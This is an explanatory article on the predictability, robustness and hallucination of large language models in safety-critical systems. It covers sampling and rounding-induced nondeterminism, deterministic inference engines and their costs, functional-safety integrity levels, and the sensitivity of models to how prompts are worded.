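# Predictability, robustness and hallucination in large language models for safety-critical systems

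## How a language model answers, and what makes a system safety-critical

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or badly damage property or the environment. Examples include flight control computers, infusion pumps, reactor shutdown systems and car brakes. Before anyone relies on such a system, its developers must show that it behaves as specified and fails rarely and in known ways.

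Language models make that hard to show. A model can give different answers to the same question, or to nearly the same question, and some of its answers are false yet read exactly like true ones. These two faults have different causes, and fixing one may not fix the other.

### From prompt to answer

A prompt is the text a user gives the model, such as "If the pressure passes 2.6 bar, the relief valve should". The software first splits this text into tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or symbol. Most English tokens are roughly whole words, but other languages break into smaller pieces. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title. The software then turns each token into a list of numbers. A neural network combines these lists with its parameters, the billions or trillions of values set during training, to compute a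 raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary.

A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities. If uᵢ is the logit of token i and τ is the temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice will be, then the probability of token i is

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes them add up to one. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that the vocabulary held only three tokens, with these invented logits:

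| Next token | Logit | Probability at τ = 1 | Probability at τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | 2.0 | 0.665 | 0.867 |
| close | 1.0 | 0.245 | 0.117 |
| remain | 0.0 | 0.090 | 0.016 |

The software now draws a token at random in these proportions. It writes "close" about one time in four at temperature 1 and about one time in nine at 0.5. As the temperature falls towards zero, the probability of the top token approaches 1. At a setting of zero, the software takes the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding. Jurafsky and Martin call it deterministic, provided that the context and the model's probabilities are identical from run to run. In deployed services, the probabilities often differ slightly between runs, even at temperature zero.

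The software appends each token it draws to the text and repeats the whole calculation until it draws a token that marks the end. If it draws "close", the next prediction starts from a text in which the valve should close, and a likely continuation is a fluent reason for closing it. No step in this loop checks the valve. The figure of 0.665 is the probability of a word in a text, not the probability that opening the valve is safe.

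Training sets the parameters that produce the logits, and it has two broad phases. In pretraining, the network predicts each next token in an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, and a program adjusts the parameters to make the correct token more likely. The network picks up grammar, facts and some arithmetic because they help it predict. For example, it makes fewer errors if it gives "2" a high probability after "The square root of 4 is".

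Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers train it on sample requests with good responses, then on pairs of responses marked with the one that people or another model preferred, and then, by reinforcement learning, on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. In the last step, models learn to write out intermediate reasoning before their final answer. This reasoning lets a model use more computation on a hard problem, but the same loop generates it, so it adds hundreds or thousands of random draws, any of which can change the answer. Users cannot always reduce this randomness. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) set the temperature to zero in its experiments, except for the reasoning models, which offer no temperature control and had to run at the providers' default settings.

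### Consistency, robustness, predictability and hallucination

Rabanser and colleagues studied how aviation, nuclear power, car making and process control define a reliable system, and applied those definitions to AI agents, which are models that act through software tools. Three of their categories matter throughout what follows. All three are independent of raw capability, so a model can get much better at its tasks on average without improving on any of them.

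Consistency means that a system gets the same result each time it runs the same task. To measure it, Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times, take the share p of runs that succeed, and compute (2p − 1)². A task scores 1 if it succeeds on every run or fails on every run, and 0 if it succeeds on half of them. An engineer who has noticed a consistent failure can at least plan around it. Determinism is stricter because it requires identical output. Two runs that give the same correct dose in different sentences are consistent but not deterministic.

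Robustness means that performance holds when the input or the conditions change in ways that should not matter. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of one customer writing "end my plan" and another writing "cancel my subscription". A model could handle "cancel my subscription" correctly every time and "end my plan" never. It would be consistent on each wording but not robust to the change in wording, and repeating a test that uses only one of them would not reveal the problem.

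Predictability means being able to tell in advance when the system is likely to fail. For language models, this depends mostly on whether the confidence attached to an answer is useful. Confidence can be useful in two ways. Calibration means that stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right, so that answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Discrimination means that right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. A model that is right on 70% of questions and reports 70% confidence on every one, however the user words them, is robust and perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the user decide which answers to check.

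A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. It is distinct from inconsistency, which is variation between a model's answers to the same question. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that a widely used chatbot, asked for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Kalai, one of the researchers, gave three different titles, all wrong. Greedy decoding on a fully deterministic system would have removed the variation, but the chatbot would have returned the same wrong title every time. Different answers can also both be true. Asked why hydrogen is dangerous, a model may answer on one run that it burns over a wide range of concentrations and on the next that it ignites at very low energy.

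Researchers often divide hallucinations into "intrinsic" and "extrinsic", but they define these terms differently. In research on summarising, according to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source document, while an extrinsic one adds something the document cannot confirm, which may be true. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark, ties the intrinsic kind to the input and redefines the extrinsic kind as inconsistent with the model's training data. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes intrinsic hallucinations as arising from internal inconsistency. In Fraunhofer IKS's *LLM Hallucination Detection and Interpretability*, which approaches the subject from safety engineering, misreporting information that the user supplied is extrinsic. If a model misreports a maintenance manual that the user supplied,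 the error is therefore intrinsic in some papers and extrinsic in others. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) warns that comparing results across benchmarks partly means comparing definitions.

A model's statement can contradict the supplied text, the facts about the world, or both. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that is given a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and then asked where he lives. It replies that he is fictional and has no real address, which contradicts the passage but is true of the world. Engineers should worry about the opposite case, in which a model faithfully copies a torque value from a superseded manual and the value is wrong for the bolt. Liu and colleagues conclude that anyone who counts hallucinations must first state which source is the reference and which takes precedence when two conflict. For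 a safety-critical task, that choice is part of the specification.

### Hazards, safety functions and integrity levels

In functional safety, a hazard is a potential source of harm. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, takes this definition from the general safety standard IEC 61508. The International Electrotechnical Commission's basic guide to that standard (IEC, 2004) explains the other terms using a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. The blade is a hazard to whoever cleans it. When the cleaner lifts the cover by 5 millimetres or more, a switch must cut the motor and apply a brake so that the blade stops within one second. Stopping the blade this way is a safety function, a task the system must perform to control a specific hazard.

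How reliable the brake must be depends on how badly a failure could hurt someone, from a bruise to an amputated hand, and on how often someone lifts the cover. This requirement is expressed as an integrity level, a grade that limits how often the function may fail and sets how rigorously its makers must develop it. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 to SIL 4 (the strictest), each with a numerical failure target. Carmakers use a related scale called ASIL, and aircraft makers use one called DAL.

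A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to a function, never to a device on its own (IEC, 2022). IEC gives the example of a pressure vessel whose valve must open within two seconds when the pressure reaches 2.6 bar, at SIL 2. That level covers the whole chain from the pressure sensor through the logic to the valve. A language model therefore cannot be SIL 2 by itself, and an assessment must identify what part, if any, the model plays in a specific safety function. IEC's 2004 guide adds a rule that affects general-purpose models. If one system carries out several safety functions without sufficient independence between them, the strictest level among them applies to the entire system.

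### In the loop, at the operator's side, or in the design office

A model can act inside the control loop, where its output moves a machine without a person in between. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026), an appraisal of language models in cars, describes a proposal in which a model converts the spoken command "turn right" into instructions that control the system. According to *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of such systems, models that emit actions directly have the tightest coupling to the equipment and so the weakest guarantees, whereas if a model writes control code, engineers can verify the code before it runs. It also matters whether the model performs the safety function itself or only runs equipment that a separate, conventional safety function monitors, and TR 5469 treats these as different cases.

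When a model is inside the loop, all the properties above matter at once. The blade has to stop within a second, so nobody has time to notice an odd answer and ask again. Rabanser and colleagues argue more generally that an agent that succeeds on 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works without supervision.

In an advisory role, the model informs a person who decides. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes an example that uses other kinds of machine learning, though the arrangement would also suit a language model. The system supports operators who fuel ships with compressed hydrogen. If hydrogen leaks, the system estimates the leak rate from early sensor readings, forecasts how the gas will spread, and displays the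 forecast with confidence bounds so that operators can act early. A conventional emergency shutdown, independent of the AI, still trips when the gas reaches the concentration at which it can burn. TR 5469 grades uses of AI from A1, automated decisions within a safety system, to D, where the AI is separate from the safety function and cannot affect it. Flehmig and colleagues place their system at D.

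It earns that grade because of the independent shutdown; calling it "advisory" would not have been enough. IEC's 2004 guide lists a decision support tool "where erroneous results affect safety" as an example of a safety-related system. Without the shutdown, the crew's lives would depend partly on the same forecast. An advisory system most needs to be truthful and predictable, because a person can only act as a check if something shows when to doubt the advice. *The System Hallucination Scale* contrasts a well-hedged false statement that the reader notices and discounts with a confident one that the reader acts on. Annotators give both the same label, although only the confident one causes harm.

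Models can also help engineers offline, before the system exists or between its operations. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) presents a tool that proposes hazard scenarios from a large collection of aviation incident reports. An expert reviews, classifies and accepts each scenario before it enters any certification-related material. Because there is time to check the output, inconsistency may do little damage and could even be useful, since a second run may reveal a hazard the first missed.

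The draft of TR 5469 accordingly rated AI used in developing a safety function as less critical than AI within one. KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, a commentary by two German occupational-safety specialists, objected that this grading ignored the actual risk from the system as a whole. The objection has some force, because errors made during development do end up in the finished system. IEC's 2022 overview cites a British study of 34 incidents with control systems, which found that the specification was the primary cause in 44% of cases and that more than 60% of the failures were in the system before it entered service. It is much harder for a reviewer to notice a real hazard that a model has left out than to delete a false one it has proposed, and if nobody notices the omission, the engineers will build no safety function against that hazard.

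## Why the same input can give different outputs

A language model's answer can change from run to run because the software draws tokens at random and because the computed logits vary slightly. Developers add the random draws on purpose and can switch them off by setting the temperature to zero, but the variation in the logits remains. It comes from rounding, combined with the way servers share their processors among many users. Engineers now know how to remove this variation, but doing so usually slows the system.

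### Random draws can be repeatable

A computer produces its "random" draws from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same draws. If the seed and the logits are the same, a model at temperature 0.7 writes the same text every time. This takes some care on a server that handles many requests at once. SGLang, a widely used open-source program for running language models, computes the random numbers from the seed by a fixed formula, so the same input and seed always give the same token (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026, *LLM-42*).

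Sampling therefore doesn't prevent a system from being deterministic. The harder problem is that the logits themselves vary.

### How rounding changes a logit

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits. Many language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps eight significant binary digits. In this format, the storable numbers between 4 and 8 are 0.03125 apart, and the processor rounds anything in between to the nearest one. The gaps grow with the numbers, so logits between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart (*Vega-Fafnir*, 2026).

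Because of rounding, the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions. Take 4 + 0.01 + 0.01 in bfloat16:

- From left to right, 4 + 0.01 is 4.01, which rounds back to 4. Adding the second 0.01 gives 4 again.
- If the processor adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.02. Then 4 + 0.02 is 4.02, which is closer to 4.03125 than to 4, so the result is 4.03125.

Suppose this sum is the logit for "open" in the sentence about the relief valve, and the logit for "close" is exactly 4. The two tokens tie if the sum is computed in the first order, but the logit for "open" is one rounding step higher in the second. SGLang breaks ties by choosing the token that comes first in the vocabulary, which could be "close".

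The example is simplified. Real routines usually keep the running total in a finer 32-bit format and round it when they store it, so changing the order of the additions changes the stored result less often. But a large model performs billions of additions for each token, and small differences in one layer carry into the next. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) includes a short program that adds the same eight numbers in 10,000 shuffled orders and gets 102 different answers, although the true sum is zero.

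### Why the order changes with other people's traffic

Language models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which contain many cores that calculate at the same time. To keep the cores busy, a server processes many users' requests together in a batch. The GPU routines, called kernels, divide the work according to the size of the batch.

*CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which a GPU with two cores adds four numbers, a, b, c and d, for each request. If there is only one request, the kernel splits the sum so that both cores are used. One core computes a + b, the other computes c + d, and the kernel adds the results: (a + b) + (c + d). If there are four requests, each core can take whole requests and add the numbers in each one in order: ((a + b) + c) + d. Both methods give the same total in exact arithmetic, but rounding can make the totals differ.

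Users cannot control how many other requests arrive at the same time as theirs. The batch size therefore varies unpredictably for each user, which changes the order of the additions and the last digits of the logits.

If a server could receive exactly the same requests in the same batches, it would give exactly the same answers. Thinking Machines Lab has good evidence for this. When it multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last bit. Some GPU routines do add numbers in order of arrival, but the ones that generate text don't, and Gond and colleagues report the same. Engineers often give a different explanation, in which the order of addition depends on which core finishes first. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) also attributes the order to the scheduling of parallel threads. If Thinking Machines Lab is right,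 engineers can leave the parallel hardware alone and only need to stop the batch from changing the order.

### From a last digit to a different answer

These differences usually have no effect, because one token is much more likely than the others. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between the top two logits at 2.6 million positions in three small models. The median gap was between 4 and 19, depending on the model. Even a gap of 4 makes the top token about 55 times as likely as the runner-up. But at about 1% of positions the gap was below 0.1, and switching GPU types typically shifted it by about 0.06.

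Other measurements also suggest that outputs differ when the top two tokens are nearly tied. In *FACT* (2026), two ways of computing the same next token in bfloat16 gave different tokens at 128 of 12,800 positions, and at all 128 the top two logits were within two rounding steps of each other. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) compared number formats and found that the numerical error was about as large where the outputs agreed as where they diverged, but the gap between the top two tokens was smaller where they diverged.

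Yuan and colleagues give an example in which the model's most likely next word changed between two runs on the same question. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so it continued a different text from that word on. Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests one at a time and then again under normal traffic. The two outputs for each request usually matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most pairs diverged again almost immediately.

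Long answers are more exposed. If each token has a probability p of flipping, the chance that an answer of L tokens contains at least one flip is

1 − (1 − p)^L

If each token has a one in a thousand chance of changing (p = 0.001), an answer of 100 tokens changes about 10% of the time, and a reasoning trace of 5,000 tokens changes more than 99% of the time. Cooper and colleagues used this formula with their measured gaps and shifts to predict how many problems would produce diverging outputs. Their predictions were typically within a factor of about 1.5 of the measured rates.

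When the text of an output changes, the final answer often stays the same, but not always. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. One small reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, and the length of its answers varied by about 9,000 tokens. That set has only 30 problems, so a single answer changes the score by more than 3 points. On a larger set of mathematics problems, the same model's accuracy varied by about 1 point. More than 90% of the individual texts still diverged, so the stable average gives little help to an engineer who has to predict one particular output.

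### The Thinking Machines experiment

To test the explanation, Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the statement that Feynman was born on May 11, 1918. At the 103rd token, 992 of them continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of New York City. The other differences arose at later tokens.

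The researchers then replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, which give a request the same result regardless of how many other requests are in the batch. All 1,000 texts were identical. Because the model and prompt stayed the same, the experiment is strong evidence that batching caused the variation.

The fix slowed processing. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 short requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version. A better attention kernel cut this to 42 seconds.

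### How kernels become batch-invariant

Only operations that add up many numbers need to change. A language model has three main ones.

**Normalisation** rescales the list of numbers that represents each token, which requires adding up their squares. A batch-invariant kernel gives each token's whole list to one core, which always adds in the same order. When there are fewer tokens than cores, an ordinary kernel splits each list to use the idle cores, and this changes the order. The batch-invariant kernel leaves those cores idle, which loses little time because small batches finish quickly.

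**Matrix multiplication** accounts for most of a model's computation. Ordinary software chooses a kernel based on the size of the matrices, and some kernels split long sums across cores. GPUs also have special instructions for multiplying small blocks of numbers, and each instruction may add the numbers in a different order. Thinking Machines Lab used one configuration for all sizes, which made multiplication about 20% slower than with the standard library.

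**Attention**, the step in which the model combines information from earlier tokens, is the hardest of the three to make batch-invariant. Its sums run over all the earlier text, and the software caches results for that text to avoid recomputing them. The order of addition must not depend on how much of the text is already cached, so the kernel has to put old and new entries in the same layout before it starts adding. Long texts also need to be split across several cores. An ordinary kernel chooses the number of parts to suit the load, and might divide 1,000 earlier tokens into four parts of 250. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of the parts instead, for example three of 256 and one of 232, so the boundaries stay the same when the load changes.

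### What determinism costs

SGLang and vLLM, another widely used open-source program, have both adopted batch-invariant kernels. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller slowdown than the original version had. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* reports the slowdown for reinforcement learning, in which the model generates text and learns from it. The published slowdowns vary widely, partly because some sources report extra time and others report lost throughput. The table converts them all to the time needed for the same work.

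| Measured by | Setting | Time, if ordinary mode takes 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | 8-billion-parameter model, improved version | 1.6 |
| LMSYS | SGLang's deterministic mode | 1.3 |
| Gond and colleagues | SGLang, 8-billion-parameter model | 1.3 to 1.6 |
| vLLM | Reinforcement learning, 1.7-billion-parameter model | 2.4 |
| Zhao and colleagues | vLLM, three large models | up to 3.8 |

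One request that needs a deterministic answer slows down every request in its batch, because the whole batch has to use the slower kernels. When Gond and colleagues tested SGLang with 11 requests, it generated 931 tokens per second, but 415 when one of the 11 needed a deterministic answer.

Their own system, LLM-42, avoids this by generating text with the ordinary fast kernels, then recomputing a window of recent tokens in a fixed-size batch, where the order of addition is always the same. If the tokens match, it releases them to the user. If not, it keeps the text up to the first mismatch, uses the recomputed token there, and continues generating. With one deterministic request among 11, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second. But the number of times it has to regenerate text varies, so the response time does too, which would be a drawback in a control loop with a deadline.

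CoRun, a system by Zhao and colleagues, prevents this variation. Most ordinary kernels give a request the same result anywhere in the batch, as long as the batch size is fixed. CoRun therefore processes each prompt alone, and during text generation it pads the batch with dummy requests to a fixed size, which was 256 in the experiments. It also disables the few operations whose results depend on a request's position in the batch. Its throughput was 15% to 324% higher than with vLLM's batch-invariant kernels.

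Neither system is better in every case. CoRun wastes most of its work when few requests are active. With a single request, it was slower than the batch-invariant kernels once the batch had more than 64 places. LLM-42 suits traffic in which few requests need determinism. Its developers found that it usually beat SGLang's deterministic mode even when every request needed determinism, while Zhao and colleagues found it slower than vLLM's. The two groups used different models and software, which may explain the conflict. Zhao and colleagues also found that LLM-42 discarded 18% of its tokens on an 8-billion-parameter model and 45% on a mixture-of-experts model, a design that sends each token through only some parts of the network, where a small rounding difference can change which parts are used.

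These downsides matter most to companies that serve many users. A machine with its own GPU that handles one request at a time always has a batch size of one, so it could avoid the variation from batching with little downside. It would still have to control the other ways the software can divide the same work.

### What deterministic modes miss, and what a proof adds

Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, looked at how the order of addition can change even when the batch size does not. The order can depend on whether the server reads a long prompt in one piece or in several chunks, and on whether it reuses cached results from an earlier request that began with the same words or computes them afresh.

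They begin with a formal definition. Let W be the configuration: the model's parameters, the number formats, and everything about the hardware and software that can affect the values. For each request r in a run T, view(r, T) is the list of outputs in order, where each entry holds the exact bits of all the logits and the token that the system chose. A system is deterministic if, for any two runs T₁ and T₂ with the same W, and any two requests r₁ and r₂ with the same prompt and the same initial state of the sampler,

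view(r₁, T₁) ≤ view(r₂, T₂) or view(r₂, T₂) ≤ view(r₁, T₁)

Here ≤ means "is the beginning of", since one run may have got further than the other. The definition is stricter than requiring the same text, because two runs could have different logits and still choose the same tokens. An engine that never produced a token would satisfy the definition, so a safety function with a deadline needs a separate guarantee that the system will answer in time.

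Qin and colleagues then tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang on two small models, each with two attention kernels, FlashAttention 3 and Triton. They varied the batch, the chunk size, and whether the cache already held part of the prompt. They also compared logits computed while generating a text with those computed while processing the same text as a prompt. The table shows how many pairs matched exactly.

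| Model | Mode and attention kernel | Batch | Chunks | Generating or reading | Cache reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | vLLM, either kernel | 296/296 | 90/90 | 384/384 | 14/14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SGLang, FlashAttention 3 | 296/296 | 90/90 | 384/384 | 14/14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SGLang, Triton | 296/296 | 90/90 | 3/384 | 13/14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | vLLM, FlashAttention 3 | 193/296 | 0/90 | 5/384 | 11/14 |
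| Gemma 3 4B | vLLM, Triton | 242/296 | 0/90 | 192/384 | 13/14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | SGLang, FlashAttention 3 | 206/296 | 70/90 | 5/384 | 10/14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | SGLang, Triton | 256/296 | 70/90 | 3/384 | 9/14 |

On Gemma, every deterministic mode failed every kind of test at least once. One reason is that some of Gemma's layers use only nearby text. FlashAttention 3 divides the work differently depending on whether the longest text in the batch is long enough for this limit to matter. One user's long document can therefore change the logits for another user's short question. A mismatch in the logits often leaves the text unchanged, and Qin and colleagues do not count every mismatch as a bug. But an engineer who had tested "deterministic mode" only on Llama could easily have assumed that it would also work on Gemma. vLLM's documentation for its mode, *Batch Invariance*, describes the feature as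 still under active development.

Vosti, the engine that Qin and colleagues built, matched all 5,488 pairs across seven models. It also has a two-part proof. A program called Verus checks a proof that the engine gives each kernel the right inputs, so that the logits depend only on the request's own text, however the engine schedules its work or reuses its cache. A second program checks that each kernel performs the same operations in the same order for a given request, whatever else is in the batch. The proof of the engine is about 65,000 lines long, for about 14,000 lines of working code.

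Qin and colleagues' proof depends on the unproved correctness of the compiler that turns the kernels into GPU instructions, the GPU itself, the program that checks the kernels, and the connection between the two parts of the proof. It also assumes that no number in the attention step becomes infinite or undefined, which the engine does not check while it runs. Vosti runs on a single GPU and does not support mixture-of-experts models, which excludes many of the largest models. It generates text 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but more slowly than the ordinary modes and SGLang's deterministic ones.

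### Is determinism desirable?

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that deterministic inference is harmful. They say that a language model represents a range of possible answers, and that fixing one of them hides the model's uncertainty. They also argue that deterministic inference suppresses abilities that appear only over several attempts, reduces reasoning to a single path, and makes models look safer in tests than they are.

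The first experiment tested 17 models on four standard language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers reworded the questions without changing the right answers and measured how much of its original accuracy each model kept. In the "deterministic" condition, the model answered each question once at temperature zero. In the "stochastic" condition, it answered ten times at a temperature such as 0.7, and the researchers scored its most common answer. Claude kept 79% to 82% of its accuracy in the first condition and 85% to 91% in the second.

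This comparison sets one answer against a vote among ten, and voting can improve accuracy by itself, so it does not test determinism. It also wrongly equates deterministic inference with temperature zero. LMSYS reports that SGLang's deterministic mode works with random sampling, and the definition in Vosti includes the state of the sampler. A developer could run the ten samples with ten fixed seeds, take the vote, and get exactly the same ten answers the next day. A fair test would compare ten seeded samples on a deterministic engine with ten on an ordinary one. The two sets would differ only in rounding noise, and there is no reason to expect that noise to make a model more accurate.

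The argument is stronger against relying on a single greedy answer. If a system will use random sampling in service, testers learn little about its rare and dangerous outputs from one run at temperature zero, and they need many samples. Even if the system will run deterministically at temperature zero, a harmful answer that never appears for one prompt may appear for a slightly different one. Joshi and colleagues also note that a prompt that defeats a deterministic model's safeguards once will defeat them every time. This helps an attacker, but it also lets the developer reproduce the fault and confirm a repair.

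Joshi and colleagues themselves call deterministic modes indispensable for debugging and for regression tests, which check that a change to the software has not broken anything. Developers of safety-critical systems do a great deal of both. After an accident, investigators would also want to replay what the model produced. The case for determinism is strong for these purposes. The objections to it are about how many answers to sample.

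### What the fix leaves unsolved

Engineers can remove run-to-run variation if they accept slower performance and check that their deterministic mode works for their model. Determinism does not make the answers true. As Qin and colleagues point out, even an engine that always returned the same token would be deterministic. It also does not make a model robust, because a prompt with one extra comma is a different input, and determinism does not require similar inputs to produce similar outputs.

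The guarantee also no longer holds when the hardware changes. Cooper and colleagues ran three models at temperature zero on three types of NVIDIA GPU. For 31% to 100% of problems, depending on the model and the test, at least one GPU type produced a different text. On a single type of GPU, changes in the batch altered at most about 25% of texts. Different GPUs use different kernels, and their special multiplication instructions round differently in ways that NVIDIA does not document.

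Higher-precision arithmetic reduces divergence but does not eliminate it. Yuan and colleagues developed a method that stores the model in bfloat16 and calculates in 32 bits. In tests by Cooper and colleagues, it cut divergence between GPUs to about half a percent or less. But near ties occur at every scale, so a tenfold increase in precision reduces flips only about tenfold. Cooper and colleagues instead fixed the order of addition in the matrix multiplications for all three GPUs. Only one problem then diverged in all their tests, and they traced it to an attention kernel they had not changed. It is still unknown whether this method works across GPUs from different manufacturers.

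Sometimes the input has changed without anyone noticing. One of the models Cooper and colleagues used automatically adds the current date to its prompt. When their tests ran past midnight, outputs diverged on up to 38% of problems for that reason alone, which looked like a hardware effect until they held the date constant. Joshi and colleagues point out that providers of online models can also replace a model without changing its name, and no choice of kernel can prevent the resulting differences in output. An operator who wants to rely on tested behaviour has to freeze the model, the software, the hardware and the hidden parts of the prompt, and repeat the tests whenever one of them changes.

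## Why similar inputs can give very different outputs

An operator can keep the model, software and hardware unchanged, but cannot control how people word their questions. One technician may type "2.7 bar, valve still shut, what now?" while another reports the same fault in two polite sentences. Even a deterministic system may give them different answers. Changing the wording, the layout or the order of the facts can alter the output, as can adding an irrelevant remark.

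### Robustness needs a distance

For an image classifier, researchers can state robustness exactly. If F(x) is the class that the classifier assigns to image x, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, write the condition as

‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε ⟹ F(x) = F(x′)

The left side measures how far apart two images are, pixel by pixel, and ε is the largest change the classifier must tolerate. Anyone can compute this distance. If ε is small enough, the two images look the same to a person.

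The matching condition for a language model M would be

d(x, x′) ≤ ε ⟹ M(x′) ∈ A(x)

Here d is the difference in meaning between two prompts, and A(x) is the set of acceptable answers to x. The outputs only have to be acceptable, so they can differ.

Researchers have no agreed formula for d. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) uses a distance condition of this kind, but says only that the distance often accounts for semantic similarity and grammar. The set A(x) is also hard to define. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) points out that researchers disagree about how models should behave, and that a fair test has to compare whole distributions of possible responses.

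Edit distance is the number of characters someone must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. It is well defined, but it measures differences in spelling rather than meaning. "5 mg" and "50 mg" are one edit apart but differ tenfold, while "Keep the valve shut" and "Do not open the valve" are many edits apart but mean the same thing. Researchers could instead compare the lists of numbers that a neural network computes for the two texts, but their definition of meaning would then include that network's mistakes.

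In practice, judges decide whether two inputs are close in meaning. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asked models which of two things they would attend to first, such as an unframed watercolour or a dog in a waterproof coat when it starts to rain. Two judges checked every reworded question, and the researchers discarded any that either judge objected to.

### How a rewording changes the answer

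Ordinary training does not require a model to treat two wordings alike. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis, writes the usual objective for a batch B of training examples as

L = (1/|B|) Σ ℓ(x, y)

where ℓ(x, y) is small if the model gives a high probability to the correct answer y after the prompt x. Each example contributes its own term, and no term compares the answers to two versions of the same question. If the model answers both versions in the same way, that is a by-product of learning each one well.

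Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, looked at what happens inside small open models, with up to 4 billion parameters. They put the same questions into 12 prompt templates with the same meaning and compared the hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. In one model, the distance between the hidden states of two versions grew from almost 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. If Δh is this difference and g is the gradient, which measures how strongly the answer's log probability reacts to the hidden state, then for small changes

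|Δ log p| ≤ ‖g‖ · ‖Δh‖, approximately

If the right-hand side is large, the two versions can get very different probabilities, but they may not. When Liu and Chu forced the hidden states to be equal at a chosen layer, sensitivity fell, which supports their explanation. They also found that the template usually influenced the logits more than the question did.

Their comparison with image classifiers is weaker. They argue that an image network moves pictures of the same class closer together, while language models move equivalent prompts further apart. But they scaled the image network's vectors to length one before measuring, which limits the distance between any two to 2. A distance of 70 must come from unscaled vectors, so some of the growth in distance may only reflect vectors getting longer in later layers.

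Models also learn surface cues, which are features of a text that go along with the right answer in the training data without being the reason for it. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) planted such a cue by training three sizes of the open model OLMo 2 on 21,606 statements about real places, people, organisations and creative works, with a different sentence structure for each topic. The structure carried no information about the facts. The 13-billion-parameter model was right 94% of the time when tested on the same topics with their familiar structures, but 40% of the time when a topic was given another topic's structure. The smaller models fell from 93% to 42% and from 92% to 51%.

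The researchers also replaced key words with their opposites, which turned "Where is Paris located?" into something like "Where is Paris undefined?" The models still gave the original answer at least 90% of the time. With random words in the same grammatical pattern, they did so only 13% to 24% of the time, so the structure alone was usually not enough to produce that answer.

Since Shaib and colleagues built the correlation into the data, their experiment shows that models can pick up such cues, but not how often they do. Evidence from finished models is mixed. OLMo 2 7B scored 0.85 on a sentiment task with familiar sentence structures but only 0.48 with structures from another domain. Llama 4 Maverick, a larger model, fell only from 0.84 to 0.81 on a test of logical inference.

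Like rounding noise, a rewording changes the output only if the top token loses its lead, but a rewording can shift the logits much further. In the valve example, "open" led "close" by 1.0. Noise of about 0.06 could not reverse that order, but a rewording that lowers the logit for "open" by 0.6 and raises the one for "close" by 0.6 would. Narrow leads are still the easiest to reverse. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) describes earlier research in which models that were more confident in their tokens were also more stable when the prompt changed.

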